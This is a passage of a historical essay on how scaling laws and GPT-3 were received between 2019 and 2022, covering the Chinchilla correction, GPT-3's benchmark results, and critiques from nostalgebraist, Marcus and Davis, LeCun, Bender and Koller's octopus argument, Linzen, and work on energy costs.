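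The formulas had forecast GPT-3's loss successfully, but admirers of the model also conceded that they could not have predicted its abilities from its loss. Branwen thought that no one would have predicted its creative writing from its scores on standard language benchmarks. He asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that such abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

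### How the papers were received in 2020

The scaling-law paper had its greatest immediate effect inside OpenAI. The GPT-3 team cited its analysis as the reason for training "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". One of their smaller models, with about 3 billion parameters, took roughly as much compute to train as Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, which was almost ten times smaller. Outside the company, Branwen saw mostly "disdain for the scaling hypothesis" among machine-learning researchers on Twitter. He was a committed supporter of the hypothesis by then, so his impression is only modest evidence of what the field thought.

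The writer nostalgebraist had made a "big deal" of the contradiction between the formulas when the first paper appeared, and he returned to it after Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in their image models and suggested an explanation. In *the scaling “inconsistency”*, he compared text to a quarry and a model to the machine that works it. A better machine gets more out of each load of stone, so improving the machine helps for a while. Once it extracts nearly everything the first time, the only way to get more is to find a bigger quarry. According to a chart in the Henighan paper, GPT-3 had almost reached the point where only more text would help.

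He concluded that developers would soon have to spend less of their additional compute on larger models and more on training with more text. He didn't think this refuted the scaling hypothesis, but he doubted that enough text existed and expected that scaling on text alone would "not continue productively much past GPT-3". He thought a smarter successor would probably have to learn from images or other media too.

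His estimate of the supply was too low. He took Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to contain 410 billion tokens in total. That was only the part OpenAI had kept after filtering some of the archive's monthly collections from 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. One reader also objected that he was undervaluing sources such as the code-sharing site GitHub, where people discuss far more than code. His advice to put more compute into data held up much better, though for a different reason than the one he gave.

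### Chinchilla's correction

At the end of 2021, DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* reported that models of 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters followed an approximate power law, but that Gopher, with 280 billion, deviated noticeably from it. Gopher stayed on the trend for a collection of books but was far from it on many other test sets. The team suggested that either they had trained Gopher on too little text or the power law was breaking down at that scale. These results alone could not show which explanation was right, and a skeptic could reasonably favour the second.

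In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published strong evidence that the problem was too little text. According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, Hoffmann's team trained over 400 language models and found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, so doubling the parameters should mean doubling the tokens. The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size.

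The two rules produce very different results. The table shows how each would have divided the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. The version of Kaplan and colleagues' rule used here comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' rule | 510 billion | 100 billion | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
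| Chinchilla's ratio | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 20 |

OpenAI had only partly followed its researchers' rule, which limited the error. Even so, by Chinchilla's standard, GPT-3 was more than three times too large for its compute budget and was trained on less than a third of the text it should have been.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the error to the omission of embeddings from Kaplan and colleagues' parameter counts, combined with the small scale of their experiments. One of their small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 0.4 million parameters without the embeddings and another 6.4 million in the embedding table for its 50,257-token vocabulary. In GPT-3, embeddings are less than 1% of the total. Leaving them out therefore makes small models look much smaller than they are but barely changes the count for large ones, so the best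 model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. The paper's simulation of the Chinchilla experiments under the earlier conditions gave an exponent for this growth close to 0.73 instead of 0.50.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets, then found three causes for its difference from Chinchilla's. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, had spent too long warming up (gradually raising the size of the adjustments at the start of training), and had not tuned the training settings separately for each scale. With all three corrected, the results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

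Chinchilla's analysis also had faults. Hoffmann's team had estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in several ways, including by fitting a formula of the same general form as Rosenfeld and colleagues'. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published values for this formula did not fit the data well. Their corrected values agreed with the results of the team's other methods, which strengthened the case for increasing model size and data together.

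The basic finding of 2020, that loss falls as a power of compute, held up better than the advice on how to allocate compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which draws on many published models, estimates that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, almost exactly the 2020 figure. The paper also helps explain why the mistake in the allocation advice was hard to spot. The 2020 and 2022 curves have similar slopes between about 0.1 and 100 petaflop/s-days, where most of those models lie, and diverge strongly only outside that range. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again found approximate power laws for both loss and best model size in ordinary language models.

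The predicted breakdown depended on Kaplan and colleagues' faulty advice about how much text to use. Their two formulas for loss crossed because they had the text growing only as C^0.27, where C is compute. If it grows as C^0.5, as Chinchilla's ratio requires, their data formula has the loss falling as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the C^−0.05 of their compute formula. The two lines are then nearly parallel, and they cross far beyond any compute that anyone could buy. Loss still cannot fall forever, since loss on language has a floor and the supply of text is finite. But the estimate of 10^4 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats came from a rule that gave large models too little text, so it did not measure the limits of language.

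## 2020: how GPT-3 was received

The scaling formulas had forecast GPT-3's loss, but most people who heard of the model in 2020 wanted to know what it could do. OpenAI first described its abilities at the end of May in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a long paper made up mostly of benchmark scores. From June, it also let selected outsiders use GPT-3 through an API, which allowed their programs to send text to the model and receive its continuation. Several researchers who tried the model this way were more impressed than one would expect from the scores alone.

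### What the paper reported

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters. The team tested it without any fine-tuning. To get a translation, for example, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then an English sentence alone. The most probable continuation is a French version of that last sentence. In few-shot prompting, they included as many examples as would help, usually 10 to 100, within GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. They also tried giving it one example (one-shot) and only an instruction (zero-shot).

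Criticism from 2019 partly motivated the GPT-3 team. Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of labelled examples, and experiments on BERT by McCoy's group and by Niven and Kao had shown that a model can score well by exploiting quirks in those examples. The team cited both studies and argued that a model shown only a few examples has less opportunity to do this.

On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 saw 32 examples of each task. The figures are percentages, and all except the average are for accuracy.

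| SuperGLUE task | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tasks | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
| Picking the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| Filling a gap in a news summary (ReCoRD) | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

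GPT-3 beat BERT-Large by less than 3 points on average despite having about 500 times as many parameters, but it saw only 256 labelled examples across all the tasks, while BERT-Large had learned from 125,000. On the word-sense task, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even though the team tried several wordings of the question. It was generally weak at comparing two sentences.

Translation had improved far more. GPT-2 had scored 11.5 on BLEU for French to English and 5 for English to French, and GPT-3 scored 39.2 and 32.6. The best systems the team could find that had trained on paired translations scored 35.0 and 45.6, although the team suspected that better ones existed for translation into English. GPT-3 was much weaker at translating into other languages, probably because 93% of the words in its training text were English. It scored 21.0 for English to Romanian, while the best system trained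 on paired translations scored 38.5.

The arithmetic results were the most striking for anyone interested in scale. On 2,000 problems of each kind, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than a tenth of anything harder. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for parameters predicted a drop in loss of only about 18% between those two models, which gave no reason to expect such a jump in arithmetic. Memorisation doesn't explain much of it. The team searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, and GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

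In another experiment, about 80 Americans tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 76% for articles by the smallest model.

The team openly acknowledged the method's limits. GPT-3 contradicted itself, lost coherence over long passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. It needed far more training text than anyone reads in a lifetime. The team could not tell whether it learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognised tasks it had seen in training. They also warned that running a model of this size was expensive and inconvenient.

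GPT-3's builders also thought that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", because this training gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and handling things. They suggested additions such as learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and images. They did not claim in print that a larger text predictor would reach general intelligence by itself.

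### A disappointed reader

Accounts differ on how much attention the GPT-3 paper received. Branwen wrote at the time that the announcement seemed to have "sunk almost without a trace". McCoy recalled in Quanta Magazine's oral history that everyone had just read the paper and was gossiping about it, though his memory may include the months after people began to use the model.

Within days of the GPT-3 paper's release, nostalgebraist wrote a critique, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". He was a language model enthusiast who had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least 11 collections of text and used it to run a Tumblr bot. He argued that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2" and did not merit a new version number, because by 2020 everyone knew what increasing a model's size could do.

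He was also unconvinced that GPT-3 learned from the examples in its input. On one chart, its SuperGLUE score rose when the team gave it one example instead of none, then stayed almost flat as they added more. He had at first overlooked another chart, on which larger models gained more from extra examples, and he admitted that it was more impressive. The arithmetic tests puzzled him because the team had supplied 50 solved problems each time. A model that already knows how to add needs only a hint that addition is wanted, so most of those examples would be redundant. If GPT-3 was instead working out the rules from the examples, it was a general reasoner, and he thought OpenAI would have emphasized that much more. To distinguish between the two explanations, he proposed a test in which the plus sign would stand for an invented operation.

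nostalgebraist's favourite experiment in the GPT-3 paper took up less than a page. OpenAI made up words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and GPT-3 used all five it was given plausibly in sentences. Marcus had criticised GPT-2 for failing at this sort of thing. nostalgebraist could not understand why OpenAI had run dozens of tests he found duller at every model size but had tried this one only a handful of times.

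He reposted the critique on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI, replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that the same design would become more capable with size, and that OpenAI had now confirmed this. Another commenter had known of the earlier large models but "didn't quite believe it, deep down", and had expected some hidden catch. After GPT-3, this commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from about 60% to 90%, but their probability of some transformative form of AI within five years rose only from about 20% to 30%.

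nostalgebraist examined the charts of GPT-3's performance on individual tasks and found that many scores, including those for the word-sense task and most of the reading-comprehension tests, had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below the scores of fine-tuned models. A commenter called dxu replied that a score might level off because the model's design was unsuited to the task, or because the model was still too small, in which case the score could suddenly rise at some larger size. dxu listed eight tasks on which such a rise seemed to have happened, including arithmetic and unscrambling words.

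nostalgebraist thought at first that this was a fair point, then looked at the charts again and decided that the jumps were noise. He may have been right about some of them, but not about arithmetic. With 2,000 problems, chance moves a score by only a point or so, and the score for two-digit addition had gone from about half to 100%. Still, a jump on one task is no guarantee of a jump on another, so the flat curves remained a reasonable ground for doubt.

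He did not dispute that loss would keep falling, and he thought that even GPT-2 understood a good deal of language. He questioned whether the gains were worth the resources. In his experience, spending a few days preparing a labelled dataset usually gave better results than anything he could do without one, and few-shot prompting needed far more compute. He also denied that few-shot prompting was a step toward general intelligence, because on most tasks he saw no clear trend toward human-level performance.

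He later withdrew some of this. He wrote that calling the paper roughly the least interesting transformer paper imaginable was "just wrong, even as hyperbole", and that his complaint about the name had been inane. He stood by his doubts about few-shot prompting but admitted that he had misjudged OpenAI's intentions. He had thought the method was a way to show off what the model knew, and the API surprised him because he had not imagined that anyone meant to sell few-shot prompting as a practical tool.

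### What people found when they used it

By mid-July, OpenAI was admitting small numbers of people to a private trial of the API. One of them, the developer and artist Arram Sabeti, tweeted that playing with GPT-3 "feels like seeing the future". MIT Technology Review quoted him in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which praised the model's output but said it brought true intelligence no closer. On 19 July Altman tweeted that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 still sometimes made very silly mistakes. In the same message he called it an early glimpse of a technology that would change the world, so he was not disputing the case for scaling.

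Christopher Potts, the Stanford linguist who had missed the transformer paper, planned to test GPT-3 on logic questions after a member of his group got early access. Expecting it to fail, he wanted to show his colleagues that it had only memorised the things that impressed them. After repeated attempts, he told Quanta Magazine, he had to admit to the group that it was "much more than a party trick".

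Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania gave GPT-3 the problems his recent doctoral students had worked on for their dissertations. He thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month, and describes his reaction as a "career-existential crisis". Nazneen Rajani was amazed that she could teach the model a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary English, but when she asked whether women should be allowed to vote, it answered no. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, studied common-sense knowledge and recalled that GPT-2 had been close to useless at it, while GPT-3 was about two-thirds good.

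People who used GPT-3 had the same model as the one in the paper, but it looked very different to them because they were comparing it with something else. The benchmark tables compared GPT-3 with systems that specialists had built and trained for each task, and it usually came second or worse. Users compared it with having no system at all, because nobody had collected a dataset or trained a specialist model for most of the things people wanted done with text. GPT-3 could make a fair attempt at many of these straight away. The tables gave a score for each task but didn't measure how many tasks one model could attempt, or how little work it took to set up a new one.

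In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen urged readers to look at GPT-3's samples instead of graphs. His own samples included poems, jokes and JavaScript tutorials that mostly worked. He suggested that someone invent a benchmark for this kind of flexibility, perhaps one like Chollet's puzzles.

Using a model directly can also mislead people. They repeat the good samples and forget the bad ones, and fluent text makes a stronger impression than a score does. Julian Michael brought up the ELIZA effect when he recalled how much more visceral GPT-3 had felt than BERT. The Quanta interviews also took place about five years later, so they rely on memory. Potts's account is stronger evidence than most of the others because he was looking for failures.

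Some researchers objected to studying GPT-3 at all. OpenAI had not released the model, so outsiders had to pay to use it and could not inspect it. Critics called research on GPT-3 "API science" and complained that nobody could reproduce it. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, considered building another benchmark but decided against it because testing GPT-3 seemed to her to be "product testing for free". These objections were about OpenAI's terms of access, and researchers could hold them regardless of their views on scale. According to Sam Bowman, they led the field to frown for a while on publishing studies that were mainly about GPT-3.

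### Branwen's case for scaling

Branwen made the fullest public case for the scaling hypothesis that year. He began by asking what a text predictor must learn as its loss falls, and gave rough figures for the loss in bits per character.

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character is equally likely |
| 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
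| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near one another |
| 2 | Word order, so that sentences begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | As much as a human reader, on his estimate |

A language model's early gains in prediction are large and need no intelligence. The errors that remain are rare and difficult. The model may describe someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, or have ice cream melt in a freezer. Fixing such mistakes barely lowers the average error, but it requires some grasp of cause and effect or of what people know and want. Branwen therefore thought that the last fractions of a bit of improvement mattered most, and that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it.

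He also explained why size should matter. A small network trained briefly relies on memorised fragments and superficial patterns because these are quickest to learn. Storing thousands of sums is easier for it than learning to add. But no network can store every sum on the internet, so with enough data, a rule for addition becomes the more compact solution. A network needs enough capacity and training to find that rule, which would explain why GPT-3 could add and the smaller models mostly could not.

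He admitted that this shows only what would follow if the loss fell far enough. There might not be enough text to teach the subtle things, or the model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or it might need a different design. He set these doubts aside because GPT-3, at well over 100 billion parameters, still followed the scaling trend, which he had expected to bend by then, and because it could learn tasks from examples without having been designed to. He also thought the next step would be cheap, estimating that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

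Branwen's threshold for human-level prediction was less secure than the rest of his argument. GPT-3's loss of about 1.73 nats per token equals 2.5 bits, and OpenAI put a token at about 0.7 words, or roughly four characters. GPT-3 therefore scored about 0.6 bits per character, already slightly below his figure for people, yet it made mistakes that no attentive reader would make. The comparison is loose because estimates for people come from guessing games on other texts. But it suggests that Branwen was wrong to treat matching the human figure as proof of understanding.

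*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on large language models found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in models much larger than GPT-3. One compared building such models to running a particle accelerator, because both need large teams with many kinds of expertise.

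### Marcus and Davis's 157 tests

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3 on 22 August in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access despite repeated requests, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. Each prompt described an everyday situation for GPT-3 to continue. In one, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell the result because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In other continuations, a host whose dining table was too wide for the doorway cut the door in half with a table saw, and a lawyer with stained trousers went to court in a bathing suit.

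Marcus and Davis published all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They discarded any prompts the game handled sensibly and did not record how many. The totals therefore show only that someone looking for failures could find plenty, not how often GPT-3 failed at common sense.

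The full list has details that the article left out. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness. In the first 45 results, which cover biological and physical situations, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 runs without randomness and in 2 of 22 with it. For the dining table and for a glass of lemonade stirred with a cigarette, the article printed a failure although GPT-3's other attempt at the same prompt had succeeded. In the failed lemonade run, the story turned to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, while in the successful one the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass.

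Marcus and Davis marked some of GPT-3's answers harshly. In one prompt, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup using eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued the story with the diner asking a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant.

Marcus and Davis accepted that more data had made GPT-3 more fluent and that it might have commercial uses, such as writing surreal fiction. But they denied that better prediction had given it reliable abilities, and they doubted that it was an important step toward general intelligence. In their view, it learned "correlations between words, and nothing more". Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reached a similar conclusion that year with a thought experiment about an octopus. GPT-3's mixed results on Marcus and Davis's prompts are good evidence that it was unreliable. They are weaker evidence that it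 had no knowledge of the world, since a system without any should not have succeeded so often on prompts chosen to make it fail.

### Whether the prompts were to blame

Defenders of GPT-3 replied that many of the failures came from poor prompts. GPT-3 continues text, and the most likely continuation of a story is not always the most sensible advice. When a story mentions that you can't smell your drink, something bad usually follows. Marcus also asked GPT-2, and later GPT-3, where his clothes were after he had left them at the dry cleaner's. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes," but nothing in the text given to either model showed that he wanted a location.

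Marcus and Davis had anticipated this reply and tested it. They put the juice story inside a list of questions about which mixtures are dangerous and offered two answers, and GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They still objected that a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. Only someone who already knows that grape juice is harmless, and so has no need to ask, can keep rewording the question until GPT-3 answers correctly.

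Both sides had a point. Success with a better prompt is good evidence that the model can do a task, while failure with an ordinary prompt is good evidence that people should not depend on it to do so. On the word-sense task from SuperGLUE, OpenAI's team tried several wordings and reported a score no better than guessing. A later comment on nostalgebraist's critique reported that Matt Brockman had closed half of the gap to fine-tuned models by changing only the prompt. A low score could therefore reflect the tester's skill as well as the model's ability, which made every flat curve in the paper harder to interpret.

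### LeCun's airplane

Yann LeCun criticized the excitement more sharply than Altman had. On 27 October he wrote on Facebook that people had "completely unrealistic expectations" of large language models, as Futurism reported. In the same post, quoted in The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020), he described GPT-3 as entertaining and "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help", but not very good at answering questions or holding a conversation, for which he thought other methods worked better. He compared trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models to building high-altitude airplanes to reach the moon.

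His evidence was a trial by Nabla, a medical technology company that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded. Nabla found GPT-3 helpful for simple administrative work and for finding information in long documents. But when a patient asked for an appointment before 6 p.m., GPT-3 overlooked the deadline. It also made basic errors in diagnosis and, in one exchange, advised a mock patient to commit suicide. Nabla concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help significantly in medicine. OpenAI already classed healthcare as a high-stakes use in its guidelines and did not support diagnosis, so the trial was a fair warning to hospitals but gave researchers little evidence about whether larger models would do better.

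According to Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post*, LeCun's main argument, which did not depend on Nabla, was that GPT-3 had no knowledge of how the world works beyond what the statistics of text contain, and that this knowledge was "very shallow and disconnected from the underlying reality". He denied that scaling up language models would lead to general intelligence, and he thought the useful abilities gained along the way would be modest. His airplane comparison allowed for continued improvement at prediction, since better airplanes do set altitude records. Another model that improved as predicted would therefore not have changed his mind.

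## 2019 to 2021: objections from meaning, cost and harm

Between 2019 and 2021, other researchers raised objections that, like LeCun's, a falling loss could not refute. They argued that predicting text cannot teach a model what words mean, that larger models cost too much money and use too much energy, or that companies ought not to build them. Several of them also predicted that scaling would stop working, which researchers could test by training a larger model.

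### The octopus argument

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand language. One argument was about using BERT to fill in the blacked-out parts of the Mueller report, the US special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, suggested they write an academic paper to settle the matter. Bender told Quanta Magazine that the paper did not end the dispute.

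Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between a linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out that intention from the form.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
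3. Form alone does not show what the speakers were referring to or trying to do.
4. A model trained only on form therefore has no way to learn meaning.
5. Because people keep talking about new things in a changing world, such a model will eventually fail a sufficiently sensitive test, even one conducted entirely in text.

This argument does not depend on the amount of text, so it applied to any future language model as much as to those of 2020.

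They illustrated it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes excellent at predicting B's replies, though it has never seen anything they talk about. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what coconuts or rope are. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help.

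Bender and Koller also gave two narrower test cases. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and must then give the output of a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests were ridiculously unfair, and their point was that the training data lacked what the tests required. They added that children do not learn language from form alone either, citing Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not pick up German from it. A machine might learn differently from children, however.

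Given this definition of meaning, most of the argument is hard to refute by pointing to what a model can do. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, one might conclude either that form does teach meaning or that accurate translation doesn't need understanding, and they leaned toward the second conclusion.

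Bender and Koller's prediction that language models would fail at some tasks was riskier, and part of it soon proved wrong. They had given GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They considered the problem beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers without a mistake. This refuted their claim about simple addition, but it did not show that GPT-3 understood what numbers are used for.

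### Michael's reply

Julian Michael, the doctoral student who had lost interest in benchmarks as a scaling game, was at the same university as Bender. He wrote a paper-length reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*, and sent her a draft so she could correct his misunderstandings. He later told Quanta Magazine that, between the lines, he was "eviscerating" the argument.

Michael first pointed out that the prediction is weak. It holds if the model would fail even one possible test, so no number of passes can disprove it. Failures don't prove much either, because, as GPT-3's defenders also argued, a likely continuation need not be a sensible one. When another researcher had BERT complete "A robin is not a ___", its top predictions were "robin" and "bird". Michael thought such a model might still have learned the facts. Text is also a skewed record of facts, since people write about black sheep disproportionately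 often because they are unusual.

Michael's main objection was to the premise that form reveals nothing about what it refers to. In his example, the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on three scales, from light to dark, from warm to cool and from vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of those words mean. When it comes ashore, A shows it examples of light, warm, vivid and their opposites. It can then pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael asked when it had learned the word, and the only answer he could accept was "partly underwater, and partly on land".

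On this view a learner needs some contact with the world, but perhaps only a small "toehold", and the structure of the text supplies the rest. The Java example suggested how small that contact could be. GitHub contains many unit tests, short checks that a function returns a given result for a given input. Bender and Koller had acknowledged this, but thought a developer would have to equip the model to recognise the tests. Michael replied that a model predicting the next token after the first half of such a check already has to compute what the function returns, without being told that the line is a test.

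Later evidence supports Michael on this point. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) surveys findings that the internal representations of a model trained only on text and one trained only on images can match closely after a simple linear transformation. If so, text contains much of the structure of the visible world. Finding the transformation still usually takes some matched examples of text and images, which would be the toehold.

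*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) criticized the assumption that "understanding" is a single thing. It argued that text is obviously enough if understanding means knowing how words relate to one another, but that a learner obviously also needs a body if it means being able to act in the world. The reply also noted that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already know something about communication.

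Branwen had run some of the octopus prompts through GPT-3, which got the sums right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about bears. Michael still did not conclude that GPT-3 understood language. He thought the need for coaxing tended to support Bender and Koller, since a person being chased by a bear would need good advice without having to coax the model. He also agreed that predicting text does not require a model to distinguish what is true from what encyclopedias, newspapers or most people say. He worried that researchers might overvalue "scaling up what we're already doing" and neglect slower work on what they were trying to achieve.

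### Experience, and the amount of text

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) cited the LAMBADA test as a sign that scaling was failing. The paper ranked what a system can learn from in five widening "world scopes": a single collection of text, the internet, sight and sound, physical action, and life among other people. Most research was at the internet stage. The paper claimed that nobody could learn language from the radio, from television or alone.

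One of their examples was whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. They thought a model trained on the internet might know that oranges and baseballs both roll, but doubted it would know how the objects feel or how easily they squash. Someone who has handled all three knows that an orange weighs about as much as a baseball but, like a banana, has a peel and can be eaten. This was in effect a prediction about what people leave out of their writing, and the example was not strong, because plenty of text mentions peel.

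Their evidence of diminishing returns came from GPT-2 and two larger models, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. All three scored below 68% on LAMBADA, within a few points of one another. A month later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported 76% for GPT-3. LAMBADA was also an odd choice of test. As *Coherence boosting* (2021) explains, people can guess the missing last word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone, so the test measures how well a model uses earlier text. Even a real plateau would not have shown that models needed to perceive or act in the physical world.

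Tal Linzen, who had helped design the HANS test, objected to the amount of text used to train recent models. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), he compared that amount with his estimate that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood.

| Learner | Words of text or speech |
|---|---|
| A person, before adulthood | Fewer than 100 million |
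| BERT (October 2018) | 3.3 billion |
| XLNet (June 2019) | 13 billion |
| RoBERTa (July 2019) | 28 billion |
| T5 (October 2019) | 130 billion |

T5, a Google model, scored within a point of untrained people on SuperGLUE and about 20 points above BERT. Linzen thought it differed from BERT mainly in scale. He complained that a leaderboard that doesn't account for the amount of training text will always rank such models above a design that learns well from a few dozen million words, so researchers might never find out which designs learn efficiently. He proposed separate leaderboards for models trained on the same fixed corpora, some smaller than 100 million words.

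The usual answer was that counting words is misleading because children also see and touch things. Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of other experience could make up for a gap of more than a thousandfold, and thought researchers should test this experimentally. GPT-3 then widened the gap to roughly two thousandfold. Linzen accepted that large models had "considerable value in applications", and denied only that they were bringing researchers closer to a machine that learns language as a person does.

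### The bill in carbon and dollars

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (June 2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of training NLP models. They ran several well-known models on their own GPUs for up to a day each, recorded the power the machines drew, and multiplied it by the training times the developers had published. They added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and assumed 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the American average.

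| | Carbon dioxide, pounds | Cost of renting the computers |
|---|---|---|
| Large version of the original transformer | 192 | $289 to $981 |
| BERT, smaller version | 1,438 | $3,751 to $12,571 |
| GPT-2 | Not estimated | $12,902 to $43,008 |
| Automated search for a better transformer | 626,155 | $0.9 million to $3.2 million |
| One passenger flying between New York and San Francisco | 1,984 | |
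| A car over its lifetime, with fuel | 126,000 | |

The search, in which a Google program tried many network designs, improved a translation score by 0.1 points and appeared to emit as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. Strubell and colleagues listed it under "Training one model", which encouraged readers to think its emissions were typical of training a model. Their estimate for BERT was more than 400 times smaller.

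Strubell and colleagues also examined the logs of one of their own projects, an award-winning program for analysing sentences. Training it once cost $52 to $175 in rented computing, but developing it took 4,789 training jobs over six months, which would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. They warned that such costs would force academics with good ideas but no money to work on something else, and they asked governments to pay for a shared computing centre.

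A month later a group at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, gave the complaint a name. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, used "Red AI" for research that buys accuracy with computing power. The cost of a result, they wrote, is proportional to

$$E \times D \times H$$

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the number of examples and H the number of experiments. Doubling all three makes the result eight times as expensive. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, between 75% and 90% aimed mainly at accuracy, depending on the conference, while few of those on language or vision aimed at efficiency. The group wanted papers to report the number of arithmetic operations behind each result, a measure that does not depend on the hardware or the local power station. An undergraduate with a laptop could then compete on efficiency.

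Schwartz and colleagues called Red AI valuable and wrote that heavy spending "still pays off in terms of downstream performance", though with diminishing returns. They did not know when performance would stop improving, or whether it would. They therefore accepted the optimists' account of the trend, but wanted the field to reward efficiency as well.

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, agreed in a December 2019 interview with Wired that scaling up deep learning made it work better and on broader tasks. But the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold a year, as Carey had calculated in 2018. An experiment might already cost millions of dollars, and Pesenti, who had a large budget himself, did not expect companies to pay hundreds of millions or billions, because nobody could afford that. He said the field would at some point "hit the wall", and he thought that in many ways it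 already had.

### Extrapolating the cost of better benchmarks

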